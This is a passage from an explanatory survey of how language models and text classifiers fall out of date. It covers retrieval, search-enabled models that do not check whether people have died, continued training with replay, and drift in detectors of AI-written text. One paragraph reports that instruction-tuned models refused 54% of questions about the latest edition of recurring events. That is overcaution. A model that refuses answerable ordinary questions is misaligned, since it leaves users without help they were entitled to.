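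Dai and colleagues then gave the models five relevant news articles per question, all published before the event. Newer articles generally helped, while outdated ones could make Llama 3 8B less accurate than it was with no articles. The downward trend remained, and most models declined slightly even when they could read the article containing the answer, although accuracy then approached 90%.

Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representation of language had become outdated and that retrieval cannot replace further training. The later questions may instead have been harder. The experiment had no up-to-date model for comparison, and the researchers used different models to write the questions after September 2024. In their reading test, Lazaridou and colleagues compared an outdated network with an up-to-date one and found no difference, though the outdated one was only a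 year older.

### Models that can search but do not check

Current models can search the web, but they have to recognise when a search is necessary. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models with search on deaths and departures from office that happened after the models' training cutoffs. Each event had two questions. One was direct, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died on 5 March 2026, is alive. The other was indirect, such as which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword for a book on programming languages. A model fails the indirect question if it recommends Hoare.

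Asked directly at high reasoning effort, the models were right about at least 96.5% of the deaths in nearly all configurations. Accuracy was much lower on the indirect questions:

| Event | Median drop, low effort | Median drop, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 40.5 points | 27.5 points |
| Departure from office | 18.7 points | 15.0 points |

In 13 of 15 configurations, more than 75% of the failures on questions about people who had died occurred because the model had not searched for whether the person was still alive. GPT-5.4 searched for 41.5% of a common set of these questions at low effort and 97.5% at high effort, where it did better than every other model. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models more readily check who holds an office because officeholders change routinely.

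The drops overstate how often ordinary requests go wrong. Phukan and colleagues kept an indirect question only if the model, with search switched off, recommended the person every time. A correct answer therefore probably came from a search, but this rule also selects the requests on which outdated memory does the most harm. Newer models have since replaced some of those tested.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models without search on the latest edition of recurring events such as the Summer Olympics. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions refused to answer 54% of the time and invented an answer 5% of the time. Refusing avoids an outdated answer, but the user still has to find the current one elsewhere.

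A moderation system can use search to find that "gammon" has become an insult, but whether a particular website should remove comments containing it depends on the site's rules. The site can write a new rule into the instructions of a model such as GPT-4o, but it still needs recently labelled comments to check whether the model applies the rule correctly. In the experiment with political tweets, new labels helped far more than new text alone.

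### Continued training on eleven years of web text

Developers can also update the model itself. Lazaridou and colleagues tested their outdated network on each new article and then trained it on that article. On the larger news collection, this closed about a fifth of the gap to the control network. On scientific abstracts, the updated network did better than the control, but learning from new text made it worse at predicting old text, a problem known as forgetting.

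Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested remedies for forgetting on a much larger scale in *TiC-LM*. They used 114 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with three billion weights on each release in turn, starting with the earliest. One remedy was replay, which mixes older text into each update. In the best-balanced version, half the text in each update came from the newest release and half from all earlier ones, and successive updates changed the weights less and less.

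The alternative was to train a new model from scratch about every two years, seven in all. Here are the perplexities compared with those of the last of the seven, which learned from all the years together:

| Method | Training tokens | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates with new text only | 440 billion | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Updates with half old text | 440 billion | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
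| New model every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Replay removed almost all the forgetting and matched repeated retraining with 2.6 times less computation. The updated model had an advantage, though, because it was trained on 440 billion tokens in total, and the last retrained model on only 220 billion. With 220 billion tokens, replay left perplexity on earlier months 2.5% higher.

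No method helped much on later months, for which perplexity was 16% to 18% higher, averaged over gaps of up to 11 years. Using a larger model did not help either. With 220 billion tokens and no replay, perplexity was 16.6% higher than that of a retrained model of the same size for a model with one billion weights, and 17.5% higher for one with three billion.

The best share of old text depends on the subject. On the documentation for NumPy, a programming library that dates from 1995, replay reduced perplexity from 7.3% above the comparison model's to 4.0% above it. On the documentation for PyTorch, released in 2016, replay raised perplexity from 0.2% below the comparison model's to 7.3% above it. Much of the replayed text was older than PyTorch and so contained no information about it.

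A model's knowledge of Wikipedia articles often peaked years after it trained on the release from the same month as the articles, even without replay. Li and colleagues suggest this is because later web pages still contain many of the same facts. Training on new text can therefore improve a model's knowledge of the past as well as erase it.

### Text written by AI

Since language models came into wide use, text classifiers have also received AI-written text, which barely existed before. The best evidence on its effects comes from detectors that try to tell it from human writing. A polished essay that only a person could have written in 2015 might now be AI-written, so its correct label is less certain.

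Human writing changes too. In a simulation for *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), detectors trained on human writing from 2010 labelled more and more human text as AI-written as the test data approached 2020, so they overestimated how much text came from AI.

New language models are a second source of drift for detectors of AI-written text. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) calls this "generative distribution drift" and reports that detectors trained on one model's text often do much worse on text from newer models. *Hitting a Moving Target* also found that detection rates fell when the language model changed, though they fell less between related models, such as versions of Google's Gemini.

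Text from newer models is sometimes easier to detect. In *LLMTrace* (2025), one detector's F1 score was 0.109 higher for each year later that a language model was released. The researchers warn against crediting recency itself. The detector had trained on plenty of text from recent commercial models and little from small, older ones, so it did better on the kind of text it had seen before. Pangram, a commercial detector, improved markedly in the tests for *Hitting a Moving Target* after an update in May 2026. Its developers retrain it on labelled text from new models, so its accuracy can recover only after those models are in use.
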